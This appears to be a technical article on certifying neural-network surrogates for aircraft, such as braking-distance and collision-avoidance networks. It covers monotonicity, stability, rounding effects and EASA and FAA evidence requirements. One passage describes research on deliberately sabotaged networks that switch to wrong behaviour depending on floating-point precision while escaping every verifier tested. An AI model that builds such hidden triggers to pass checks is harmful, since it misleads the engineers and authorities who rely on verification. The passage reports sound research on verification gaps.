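This network fails 1.5% of all comparisons, but only about one landing in 100,000 involves a violation. Almost all of the risk of a violation during landing comes from cases with a single altered brake, which contribute 0.002 percentage points to the 1.5%. Removing every other violation would reduce the share of failed comparisons from 1.5% to 0.002% but leave the risk almost unchanged.

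With a usage distribution, the engineer adds up the probabilities of the cells instead of their volumes. The total for the cells that fail throughout is again a lower bound, and adding the mixed cells gives an upper bound. The gap may be wider than before, since the 0.22% of the volume that is still mixed could include common landing conditions. It makes sense to divide the mixed cells that cover those conditions first. The distribution also needs its own evidence, and data on rare brake failures are scarce. An applicant should therefore also report the volume, which does not change when an airline flies to different runways.

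The percentage also does not measure the size of the violations, so a drop of 300 m counts no more than a drop of half a metre. Vidot proposes integrating the drop over the failing region, but a large violation in a small region can still add little to the integral. A drop of 0.5 m over 1.5% of the volume contributes 0.0075 m, while a drop of 300 m over 0.002% contributes only 0.006 m. The largest drop is more informative for safety, and the same solver can find it by maximising the difference between the two predictions.

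Finally, engineers cannot tell from a violation alone which of the two predictions is wrong. Suppose the true distances are 1,200 m for the better state and 1,250 m for the worse one. Predictions of 1,350 m and 1,300 m break the requirement by 50 m, although both are safe because they are longer than the true distances. Predictions of 1,200 m and 1,150 m also break it by 50 m, but the prediction for the worse state is 100 m too short. Engineers have to compare the failing cells with the reference model to tell these cases apart.

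### What to do with the failing region

Vidot argues that violations in a network need not prevent certification, because authorities judge the safety of the whole system. The applicant must show that the system prevents or mitigates any unsafe behaviour. He considers imposing monotonicity on the whole domain drastic, since this may reduce accuracy. On this view, the list of failing cells is more useful than the percentage, because it shows where the system needs protection.

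Developers can retrain the network, preferably with a structure that guarantees the property. The existing brake inputs do not suit such a structure, because an increase in most of them can mean either better or worse brakes. Developers could instead use four counts for each side: the brakes that are altered or worse, those in emergency mode or worse, those burst or worse, and those released. None of these counts falls when the brakes get worse, so a network that is monotone in all of them satisfies the requirement.

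A simpler option is to restrict the operating domain, so that the system could withhold its estimate in the failing cells. Crews would rarely go without an estimate if those cells represent unusual conditions, but a crew with damaged brakes may need it most.

To remove the drop between the two predictions, the margin must depend on the brake state, because a constant margin raises both equally. The software can run the network for the current state and every better one, then output the longest prediction. When the brakes get worse, the list of states only grows, so the output cannot fall. This takes at most 225 runs, or about 300,000 multiplications, and requires no solver on board. The drawback is that an excessive prediction for a good state carries over to all the worse ones.

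A run-time monitor can check whether the current input lies in a failing cell, but it receives one input at a time, and a violation involves two. If it rejects every input in a failing pair, it may reject far more than 1.5% of the domain. It could instead reject only the worse input in each pair. The crew would then lose the estimate when the brakes degrade, rather than see one that is misleadingly short. Storing one bit for each of the final grid's 2.16 million input cells would take only 270 kB.

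### Handing over to a table

A system that rejects an input still needs another way to produce an answer. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed a hybrid design for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. ACAS Xu originally used lookup tables to decide whether an aircraft should turn, and in which direction. According to slides by Pagetti (2023), replacing the tables with 45 neural networks reduces the memory needed from 4 GB to 3 MB. The hybrid keeps the original table entries wherever a network might give different advice.

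*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a method in which developers divide the input space into boxes along the grid lines of the table. For each box, a verification tool tries to prove that the network's advice is consistent with the table. If the proof fails, the table entries for that box go into a "safety net". In operation, the software searches the safety net first and runs the network only if the current input is not there.

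When a proof is unfinished in this design, the box goes into the safety net, which uses more memory but does not reduce safety. This is an advantage over an analysis that has to resolve every cell, and it lets developers stop when further proofs would take too long. Ducoffe reports stability checks of three ACAS Xu networks on 304,000 boxes. An incomplete method proved between 70% and 84% of the boxes in 7 to 15 minutes, while complete verification took 4 to 198 hours.

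Damour and colleagues also used 304,000 boxes, which covered only one time to closest approach and one speed for each aircraft. Their two best sets of networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, so the safety net had to cover less than 5%.

The 2026 safety-net study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) applies the idea to two simplified open-source systems. It runs the networks at every grid point, rather than verifying boxes, and stores the correct advice wherever the networks are wrong.

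| | Horizontal avoidance | Vertical avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per decision on a workstation processor | 20 μs | 46 μs |

Both systems are much smaller than the original tables and far faster than the required one decision per second. In the vertical system, the networks are wrong at only 2.2% of the points, but the corrections take up 99.4% of the memory. The study estimates that a more compact format would reduce the total from 223 MiB to about 20 MiB. It also warns that the full ACAS X systems have many more states, so these sizes do not predict what a certified product would need.

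The guarantee of correct advice applies only at the grid points, so the software rounds each input to the nearest one. The horizontal system has 41 bearing values between −180° and 180°. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5°, which for an aircraft 40,000 ft away is a sideways position error of about 3,100 ft. The original tables interpolate between grid points, and the 2021 proofs cover the continuous space inside each box. An applicant who relies on the grid-point check would have to justify the rounding separately.

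If a braking-distance network has a fallback, monotonicity also has to hold when the system switches between them. Suppose the true distance is 1,000 m with normal brakes and 1,100 m with one altered brake, and the network predicts 1,150 m for the normal brakes. When a brake becomes altered, the system switches to an exact fallback, which gives 1,100 m. The displayed distance falls by 50 m when it should rise, even if the network and the fallback are each monotone. Engineers therefore have to verify the combined output. Collision avoidance does not have this problem, because the network and the safety net both have to reproduce the same table.

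### A probabilistic margin against underestimates

In *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020) address a different requirement for the same function, that the surrogate must not underestimate the reference model. They bound the probability that it does. The guarantee mentioned earlier, of at most 4 underestimates in 10,000 for a network with every prediction shifted upwards, comes from this paper.

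The method counts underestimates in a random sample of inputs, then uses Bernstein's inequality to convert the observed share into an upper bound on the true probability of an underestimate. Choosing the shift after seeing the sample would normally invalidate this bound, so Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta prove a version that holds for all shifts at once. The developers can then pick the smallest shift that leaves no underestimates in the sample.

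The braking-distance test used 181,000 calibration samples and allowed a one-in-a-billion chance that the sample was misleading. The bound of 4 × 10⁻⁴ is somewhat loose for this particular shift, because a standard result for the largest of *n* independent errors gives ln(10⁹)/181,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. To reach 10⁻⁷ using this result, with the same confidence, the developers would need about 200 million runs of the reference model.

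Like the 1.5%, this figure depends on how the developers weight the inputs. If they sample uniformly, it is again a share of volume. Ducoffe notes that the choice of domain then matters, because authorities require a larger domain than the aircraft will use, and one surrogate may serve several operational domains. If developers double the domain by adding inputs for which the network never underestimates the braking distance, the probability halves without making landings any safer. If some conditions are up to 100 times as common in service as in the sample, the bound rises from 0.04% to 4%.

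The statistical method works for any kind of network, because it needs only inputs and outputs. But it doesn't locate the underestimates, so it gives engineers no list of conditions to monitor or exclude.

Formal bounds can supply such a list. Ducoffe also describes dividing the domain into parts and using linear relaxation to bound the difference between the network and the reference model in each part. If the network provably overestimates by at least 60 m everywhere, developers can subtract 60 m from every prediction and recover some accuracy.

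### Analysis without an exact solver

The mixed-integer method is exact only for piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks. According to Ducoffe, implementations in SCADE, a tool for developing safety-critical embedded software, widely use softsign, an S-shaped activation. For softsign networks, engineers need methods that calculate bounds, such as abstract interpretation.

Urban gave a tutorial at Airbus in 2025, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, on using abstract interpretation for this case. "Hyper" refers to requirements that compare several runs, such as monotonicity. According to the abstract, the tutorial was to compare several ways to calculate the bounds, but the abstract gives no results, so it does not show that the bounds are tight enough for a real braking-distance network.

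In principle, engineers could use such bounds in Vidot's algorithm. For each cell, the tool would bound how far the prediction falls when the brakes get worse. The requirement holds throughout the cell if the upper bound on the fall is zero or less, and fails throughout if the lower bound is above zero. Otherwise the cell stays undecided, and the engineers can divide it further. Loose bounds would leave more cells undecided and widen the range for the Non-Monotonic Space Coverage, but the true value would still lie within it.

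## Keeping the property in the installed software

A proof of stability or monotonicity usually applies to the trained network and assumes exact arithmetic. To install the network on an aircraft, one tool generates code from it, another compiles the code, and a small processor runs the resulting program with rounded numbers. The program's outputs usually match the network's to several digits, which is enough for most accuracy requirements. But if the proof has little margin, even a small difference may mean that it doesn't hold for the installed program.

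### What changes after training

Developers first export the network's operations and weights to a neutral file format, often ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). The definitions of these operations change over time. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 18 ONNX operator sets up to 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. A code generator therefore has to implement the operator set version that the file specifies.

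Engineers may then quantise the network, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, often as integers. They may also merge layers, for example by multiplying the scale factors of a batch normalisation layer into the weights of the layer before it. The merged layer computes the same function in exact arithmetic, but the computer has to round its new weights. The generated code may also add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding errors.

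Scaling the inputs can also add error. If the software stores speeds from 0 to 100 m/s as 8-bit integers, the steps are 0.39 m/s wide and rounding can shift a speed by 0.2 m/s. With a sensor error of 1 m/s, the stability proof must then cover 1.2 m/s. At 70 m/s and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the extra 0.2 m/s raises the change in the true stopping distance from 28 m to 34 m, which uses half of the margin below the 40 m limit.

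### Rounding the weights can reverse the direction

Suppose three units are active in some range of speeds and contribute slopes of 0.14, 0.14 and −0.26 to the output. These sum to +0.02, so the output rises with speed. Rounded to one decimal place, the slopes become 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, which sum to −0.1, so the output falls. If speed increases by 10 m/s within that range, the trained network's prediction rises by 0.2 m, while the installed network's falls by 1 m. An accuracy test with a tolerance of several metres would not reveal the reversal.

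Rounding to one decimal changes each slope by at most 0.05, so it changes the total by at most 0.15. If the original total had been at least 0.15, the rounded network could not have a negative slope here. Rounding to three decimals changes the total by at most 0.0015, so an original total of 0.02 would be enough to keep the slope from becoming negative. The calculation is harder in a deep network, where each contribution is a product of several weights and rounding can also change which units are active.

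Rounding preserves some built-in guarantees. A non-negative weight can round to zero but not to a negative number, so a network with non-negative weights remains monotone. Rounding can break the Lipschitz construction, which requires the absolute values of the weights entering a unit to add up to at most 1. The weights 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28 satisfy this, but they round to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1. Rounding towards zero avoids the problem, since it never increases an absolute value.

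### Rounding the results

Rounding only the final output cannot reverse the order of two predictions, but it can make them equal. For example, 980.6 m and 981.2 m both become 981 m when rounded to the nearest metre. A requirement that the prediction never fall therefore still holds after rounding, but a requirement that it always rise may not. A stability requirement needs a margin of up to one rounding step, because rounding can increase the difference between two predictions. For example, 984 m and 1,016 m differ by 32 m, but they differ by 40 m after rounding to the nearest 10 m.

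The same principle applies to the calculations inside the network. *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders* (Mikaitis, 2023) proves that sums and weighted sums remain monotone under IEEE 754, the usual standard for computer arithmetic, whatever the order of the additions. A ReLU network with non-negative weights therefore remains monotone in the installed software, as long as the software adds in the same order every time it runs.

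Some hardware that adds many numbers at once can, because of how it rounds, return a smaller sum when one of the numbers increases. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, Mikaitis added eight ones to 33,554,430 and got 33,554,436. When he added them to 33,554,432, he got 33,554,432. Raising one number by 2 lowered the sum by 4 because the hardware discarded all eight ones in the second case. This drop is only about one part in eight million, but it invalidates an exact proof of monotonicity. Mikaitis expects most commercial hardware of this kind to fail similar tests. Processors that add two numbers at a time under IEEE 754 do not have the problem.

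Networks with weights of both signs have no such protection, even on an ordinary processor. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If a prediction rises by 0.02 m per m/s, a speed increase of 0.001 m/s should raise it by only 0.00002 m, and rounding errors inside the network could make it fall instead. It therefore makes sense to allow these networks a small tolerance in the monotonicity requirement, such as 0.01 m.

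### Proofs that assume exact arithmetic

Many verification tools allow for their own rounding errors, but their proofs still apply to the network in exact arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that a network can behave differently when it runs in floating-point arithmetic, using networks they deliberately sabotaged. One hidden unit calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The result switches the rest of the network between normal and wrong behaviour. One such network recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits in one precision and 0.11% in the other. Every verifier they tested missed this kind of sabotage, as well as a version that depends on the order of additions.

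These results show that the tools give no guarantee for the installed program. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a unit, so proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with are not shown to be often wrong. Szász and colleagues explain that, for a guarantee to be possible, the program must always perform its operations in the same order, and the tool must calculate its bounds in that order, with the same precision and rounding rules. This is easier to achieve on an avionics processor that runs a fixed sequence of instructions than on parallel hardware, where the order of operations can vary. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already recommended modelling the floating-point details of the installed network, or using quantised networks to avoid them.

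### Proving again, keeping a margin or copying exactly

The most direct solution is to prove the property again on the final model, using the installed weights and arithmetic. In the slope example, the tool would find the slope of −0.1 and report a counterexample. This may be practical for a network as small as the Airbus one for braking distance. But rounding inside the network turns its output into a step function, which is harder for an exact solver to handle and rules out bounds on the slope. Developers also have to repeat the proof whenever the weights or the arithmetic change.

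Alternatively, developers can bound the difference between the two models and keep that much margin. If their outputs differ by at most ε at every input, the properties carry over as follows.

| Proved for the trained network | Holds for the installed network |
|---|---|
| The output changes by at most δ | The output changes by at most δ + 2ε |
| The output never falls | The output falls by at most 2ε |
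| The output never underestimates the reference model | The output underestimates it by at most ε |

With an ε of 0.5 m, developers who need a stability limit of 40 m would have to prove a limit of 39 m. For monotonicity, this method leaves a tolerance however small ε is. To rule out any fall in the output, developers have to bound the change in the slopes, as in the example with three units.

*Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) applies the margin idea to a different guarantee. The networks it studies find their output by solving an equation repeatedly until the answer settles, and a margin calculated from the weights guarantees that it will. The guarantee survives quantisation if the change in the weights is below a threshold. In tests on handwritten digits, the calculation diverged with three- and four-bit weights and converged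 with five or more bits. "Monotone" here describes the equation, so the result does not show that the output rises with an input.

The remaining option is to require the installed software to reproduce the trained model exactly. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish four levels of detail in the description of a model:

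- The mathematical formula of each operation.
- The number format, including what happens when a result is too large for it.
- The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential.
- The processor's own arithmetic units and rounding, which makes the outputs identical bit for bit.

According to Valot, Fabre and colleagues, ONNX more or less provides the first level but not the second, because it leaves overflow undefined. Overflow can break monotonicity. If an 8-bit integer with a maximum of 127 wraps around, adding 1 to 127 gives −128, whereas limiting the result to 127 would preserve the order.

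Special hardware makes the model harder to copy exactly. The Versatile Tensor Accelerator, an open-source design for programmable chips, multiplies 8-bit numbers, adds the products in 32 bits and truncates the result. If truncation keeps only the lowest eight bits, 130 becomes −126, so the software has to rescale or limit the sum first. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) replaces the accelerator's original compiler, whose many transformations were difficult to trace, with one that outputs an intermediate result after each step for engineers to check. The new compiler has been demonstrated in simulation on a small image classifier.

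If the installed software is a bit-for-bit copy of the trained model, the model's test results remain valid because the outputs are the same. But a proof in exact arithmetic does not fully apply to the copy, because it never fully applied to the trained model as a computer runs it.

### Measured differences at Airbus Helicopters

Valot, Fabre and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, developed the margin approach for accuracy requirements. For each accuracy measure, they calculate how far the installed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's before the requirement could fail. For example, the trained model's mean absolute error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so the outputs may differ by up to 0.017. R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains, gave the tightest margin. It was 0.841 against a required 0.83,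 and they converted this gap into a permitted output difference of 0.008.

The tests covered two networks, an early helicopter weight estimator and a network that calculates loads on a helicopter. The table shows the largest difference over the test samples. The permitted difference was 0.008 for the first network and 0.015 for the second.

| Number format | Weight estimator | Loads network |
|---|---|---|
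| 32-bit floating point, server | 0.0000007 | 0.0000003 |
| 32-bit floating point, avionics processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| bfloat16 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 0.02, fails | 0.01, fails |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | 0.01, fails |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fails | 0.03, fails |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fails | 0.1, fails |

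The two differences of 0.01 are below the permitted 0.015, although the paper marks them as failures. It may have truncated the figures.

The formula behind the permitted 0.008 also contains a mistake. It uses the model's average signed error, in which positive and negative errors cancel, but the worst case depends on the average absolute error. Suppose a model has errors of +1 and −1, and the installed software moves each 0.1 further from zero. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21, while the formula allows for only 1.01. Correcting the formula reduces the permitted difference for the weight estimator from 0.008 to about 0.003. The 16-bit floating-point version is then borderline, but the 32-bit versions still have an ample margin.

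These results do not establish stability or monotonicity, because the accuracy measures compare each prediction with the true value, not with other predictions. The differences are the largest ones measured, and Valot, Fabre and colleagues leave a proof of the bound to future work. They acknowledge that checking only the test set may not be enough.

### A helicopter weight estimator

The most complete published example is a later version of the weight estimator. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes its development from requirements to avionics processors, at an assumed design assurance level C. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators add up conservative estimates for fuel, passengers and cargo. A better estimate during takeoff could improve terrain warnings and maintenance planning.

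The network reads 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 time steps half a second apart. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, and it reads the steps forwards and backwards. For the installed version, the team replaced the activations inside the LSTM with clamps, which limit a value to between 0 and 1. Clamps are faster to compute than exponentials and help prevent overflow. But they change the function far more than rounding does, so a proof about the original network would no longer apply. The team notes that the network may need further training to recover its accuracy.

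The developers exported the trained network to ONNX, modelled its algorithm in SCADE and generated C code with a qualified generator, whose output needs no separate low-level tests. Reviewers compared the SCADE model with the ONNX description by inspection. On the 2,110 test samples, the mean absolute error was 1.9% of the maximum takeoff weight, below the 3% limit.

Eight of the nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format reproduced the trained model's test outputs bit for bit. The exception used fused multiply-add instructions, which round once after a multiplication and an addition instead of after each. This is usually more accurate, but it changed the outputs. A strict compiler option restored the exact match.

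Several of the successful combinations use 16-bit integers, which could not normally match a 32-bit floating-point model exactly. These were presumably compared with a 16-bit version of the trained model, though the paper does not explain this. If so, the comparison does not cover the conversion to 16 bits, the step where a slope could change sign.

The time limit was 1 ms per estimate. The fastest combination was the 900 MHz NXP T1042 processor with 16-bit integers, but Valot, Mechouche and colleagues conclude that speed is not a concern for this application and that 16-bit integers may not be worth the work of demonstrating correct scaling. For a small network, keeping 32-bit weights is therefore a practical way to avoid most of the rounding problem. The published times are measurements, and certification would also require a worst-case time.

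The paper's stability requirement is that if all inputs, scaled to run from 0 to 1, rise by the smallest step of the number format, the output must change by less than 0.001 of its range. The 16-bit integer and 32-bit floating-point versions passed on sampled inputs, with a 99% confidence bound. This tests for numerical errors, not sensor noise. If 16 bits divide the range into 65,536 steps, one step in a speed range of 90 m/s is only 0.0014 m/s. A network could meet the requirement and still move across its whole output range when the inputs change by 1.5%. Shifting all 350 inputs in the same direction can also hide instability, because their effects may cancel. The team proved one property for whole ranges of inputs, using interval bounds to show that intermediate values fit their number formats.

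Valot, Mechouche and colleagues say that *Implementation and certification of ML-based surrogate models in avionic systems*, a 2026 conference paper by Gabreau, Valot, Perotto and Pagetti, takes an approach to performance and stability similar to theirs. They consider their own treatment of stability and robustness requirements more comprehensive.

The helicopter paper makes no monotonicity claim and describes the relationship between the flight parameters and the weight as not obvious. If engineers were certain of the direction of an input's effect, the clamped LSTM would suit a built-in guarantee, because its internal values are never negative and it only adds, multiplies and limits them. If that input's weights, the recurrent weights and the output weights were all non-negative, the estimate would never fall as the input rises. The effect of this constraint on accuracy would need testing.

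Such a guarantee would also simplify updates. The software stores the weights in a separate file, so the developers can retrain the network without changing the code. To keep the guarantee, they would only need to check the signs of the new weights, in the step that already checks their size.

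## Using the evidence in an aviation approval

A proof that a braking-distance network is stable or monotone helps an applicant only if an aviation authority accepts it as evidence. In September 2026, EASA's rules for learned components were still a proposal. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees with applicants on the evidence for each project. Applicants therefore start from the standards for conventional systems and software, which already allow credit for some proofs, and use draft guidance for the rest.

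### What the existing standards allow

Engineers use ARP4761 for the safety assessment, ARP4754 for developing the system and assigning assurance levels, and DO-178C for developing and verifying the software. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that all three are based on the assumptions that engineers specify the behaviour explicitly, trace it through the design and verify it with deterministic tests. The first two assumptions do not hold for a learned model. A frozen network gives repeatable test results, but these are little evidence of how it behaves on inputs between those tested.

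Engineers treat hardware and software failures differently in a safety assessment, and a learned model blurs that distinction. Hardware parts fail at random, so engineers assign them failure probabilities. A software mistake is present in every copy from the first flight, so engineers give it no probability and instead require more rigorous development where failures would be more severe. A learned model gives wrong answers to some share of ordinary inputs even when nothing has broken and the developers have followed every step, so the safety assessment has to include this error rate. A proof that the network cannot make a particular error can simplify the calculation, because that error needs no probability.

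DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, as the formulas for stability and monotonicity do. The method must be sound, so answers from a tool like SobolBox, which only samples the outputs, would earn no credit. The applicant must also justify every assumption, including exact arithmetic if the installed program rounds. Engineers who prove a property of the source code must show that the compiler preserves it. Some tests on the target computer are always necessary, because a proof about a program does not show that the hardware runs it correctly.

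An applicant who replaces testing with proof has no test runs from which to measure structural coverage. DO-333 requires other checks instead, including one that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify an output for every input condition. Stability and monotonicity alone cannot pass this check because they are only partial specifications. The applicant can use DO-333 to claim credit for verifying these two requirements, but still needs separate evidence of accuracy.

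### Qualifying the tool that produces the proof

Tool qualification is the process of showing that engineers can rely on a tool's output without checking it. DO-178C sets the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-5 to TQL-1, the strictest, and DO-330 lists the requirements for each level.

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
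| Verifies something, and the result also justifies reducing other activities | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only verifies something | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool that only proves stability therefore needs TQL-5, even at level A. The applicant writes down what the tool should do and shows, mainly by running test cases, that it does this in the environment where the engineers use it. Benchmarks with known answers, such as the logical formulas translated into networks, would be suitable test cases. If the applicant also uses the stability proof to justify running fewer robustness tests, levels A and B require TQL-4, which adds evidence about how the tool's developers specified and verified it.

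TQL-5 is a low bar, given that even strong tools gave some wrong results in the yearly verification competition. Applicants can avoid relying on a complicated tool by checking its output. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that some logical solvers can support an answer of "unsatisfiable" with a certificate that a separate program can check. Some of these checkers have been formally verified. The applicant would then need to qualify only the checker, which is usually much smaller than the solver. EASA applies the same principle to AI-based tools in its September 2026 conference paper, which says that a tool may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified.

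The training software is a harder case because the weights it produces become part of the airborne software. EASA's objective LM-03 covers the training environment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must identify that environment and must qualify it if they claim credit for it, but the preferred approach is to rely on it as little as possible. A proof about the final weights fits this approach well because it holds regardless of which program produced them.

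### EASA's objectives for stability and robustness

EASA's concept paper, Issue 02, describes a W-shaped development process for learned components. Developers specify, train and verify the model, then implement it and verify it again as the "inference model", EASA's name for the version that runs in service. Six of the paper's objectives directly concern stability and robustness. "ODD" stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which the component is designed to operate.

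| Objective | Part of its wording | Evidence that EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms" | Effects of changes in the training data, the random starting weights and the training settings |
| LM-12 | "stability of the trained model, covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" | Verification cases with sensor noise, under nominal conditions, at singular points and in edge and corner cases |
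| LM-13 | "robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" | Singular points, edge and corner cases, out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data), and adversarial inputs; possibly formal methods |
| IMP-06 | "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" | A list of properties to preserve, and specific methods for checking them, such as formal methods |
| IMP-09 | "stability of the inference model" | The same kinds of cases as for LM-12 |
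| IMP-10 | "robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions" | Edge and corner cases, and out-of-distribution inputs |

EASA mentions formal methods under robustness (LM-13) and property preservation (IMP-06), but not under stability (LM-12), even though stability is easier to write as a formula than robustness. It says these methods "appear to be limited to local evaluations". That was already too pessimistic for small networks when EASA published it in March 2024, because Vidot had analysed a braking-distance network over its whole domain in 2022. The listed evidence is only what EASA anticipates, so an applicant can propose a proof for LM-12, but should get EASA's agreement before relying on it.

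For LM-13, EASA suggests using an exact solver to search for adversarial inputs, adding them to the collected data and retraining. The developers then have to repeat any proof for the retrained model. They also need new adversarial inputs to test it, because good performance on its training data shows little.

LM-16 and IMP-12 are final checks that the verification is complete. Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that the stability evidence for the trained model covers the whole operating domain. IMP-12 has no matching item for the inference model, although the evidence expected for IMP-09 does cover the whole domain. An applicant who read only IMP-12 might conclude that a few stability checks on the installed software are enough.

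Proving the property on the inference model can also help the applicant avoid the analysis that IMP-07 requires of differences between the training and verification platforms. IMP-07 does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform. Any optimisation that changes the model's behaviour has to go back to the learning process for verification. This would include replacing smooth activations with clamps, as the developers of the helicopter weight estimator did.

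EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) mentions no change to the stability or robustness objectives. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, also base the formal rulemaking on Issue 02. An applicant can therefore plan with the Issue 02 numbers and check them against the final text.

### Where monotonicity fits

None of the objectives from LM-11 to LM-16 or IMP-01 to IMP-12 mentions monotonicity. An applicant can still use it as a requirement on the intended behaviour or as evidence against unintended behaviour.

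If the applicant makes monotonicity a requirement on the component, the applicant must verify it under DA-10, like every other requirement captured for the component. IMP-11 adds requirements-based tests on the target platform, and the applicant should also list monotonicity among the properties for IMP-06. If the developers add the requirement from their own knowledge of physics rather than from a system requirement, it is a derived requirement, and safety engineers have to review it. They may notice, for example, that stopping distance does not always fall as brake pressure rises.

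Alternatively, the applicant can leave monotonicity out of the requirements and submit the proof as supporting evidence. EASA says that the final checks on data and learning support confidence that there is no unintended behaviour, and that two explainability objectives, EXP-02 and EXP-03, reinforce that confidence. The proof rules out one kind of unintended behaviour by showing that the predicted braking distance never falls when the brakes get worse, and engineers who know nothing about neural networks can understand it.

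Whether monotonicity is a requirement or only supporting evidence matters most when the property doesn't hold everywhere. Vidot found violations in about 1.5% of the comparisons for the Airbus braking-distance network. If monotonicity were a requirement, the network would fail it, and the applicant would have to retrain the network, restrict its domain or change the requirement. If the analysis were only supporting evidence, the applicant would have to explain the violations and show that they are acceptable. Making monotonicity a requirement is better where a violation could contribute to a hazard, because it forces a decision about each failing region.

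Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA uses "intended behaviour" to mean a model's output for inputs within its operating domain, and "unintended behaviour" to mean its output for inputs outside that domain. A monotonicity violation inside the domain is therefore a fault in the intended behaviour, so the applicant needs a requirement that forbids it.

### What each piece of evidence leaves open

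The table shows how far the different kinds of evidence go.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Models retrained with different data or starting weights | LM-11 | Whether the model in the aircraft is stable |
| Local stability proofs around test points | LM-12 for part of the domain | The rest of the domain; data quality, because the test points may not represent service |
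| Stability proof over the whole domain | LM-12 and the coverage check in LM-16 | Accuracy and generalisation |
| Monotonicity proof over the whole domain | A component requirement (DA-10) or the absence of unintended behaviour | Accuracy; human factors, such as whether crews trust the estimate too much |
| Map of the regions where a property fails | The safety assessment, and restrictions on the domain | How often the aircraft enters those regions |
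| Performance on the test data | LM-14 (generalisation) and IMP-08 (performance of the inference model) | Behaviour between test points; conditions missing from the data |
| Tests in adverse conditions | LM-13 and IMP-10 | Adverse conditions that nobody thought of |
| Comparison of the trained and inference models | IMP-06 | Faults that both models share |

Proving that a network is stable and monotone over its whole input domain does not establish that it generalises. For example, if the training data contain no landings on grooved runways, the network could be stable and monotone at every input and still be wrong by 200 m on every such landing.

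One aim of the MLEAP project was to find practical ways to meet these objectives. For stability and robustness, EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) lists empirical, statistical and formal methods as candidates, and includes the task of aligning EASA's definitions with those of ISO/IEC. The project's final summary, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024), describes the aim as checking that performance remains stable when the input data are corrupted or naturally noisy.

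Comparing overall scores measures something different from LM-12. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly. Adding noise then makes 40 correct answers wrong and 40 wrong answers correct. The accuracy is still 95%, so performance is stable, but 80 outputs have changed. To show that the model is stable, an applicant has to compare outputs for individual inputs, not only overall scores.

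MLEAP's findings on data weaken the case for checking stability only around test points. Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative, and reviewed more than 80 references. No method they tested could isolate even a subset of the factors. They describe all the methods' results as "fuzzy" and in need of rigorous expert analysis, though useful for organising an assessment. A manufacturer that proves local stability at 10,000 points must therefore defend its choice of points largely by expert judgement.

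Galibert and colleagues also warn against misreading generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data. Some bounds use norms, which measure the size of the model's weights, and for some of these, models with better bounds tend to perform worse on new data. Simple stability bounds also use the size of the weights, so a tight stability bound is not evidence that the model generalises.

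### The FAA's approach and the Overarching Properties

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. If a project raises a new certification question, the applicant and the FAA agree on a method of compliance and record it in an Issue Paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an approved Issue Paper for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot. The function uses a compact neural network in place of a slower algorithm. It is level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and test results on accuracy and reliability.

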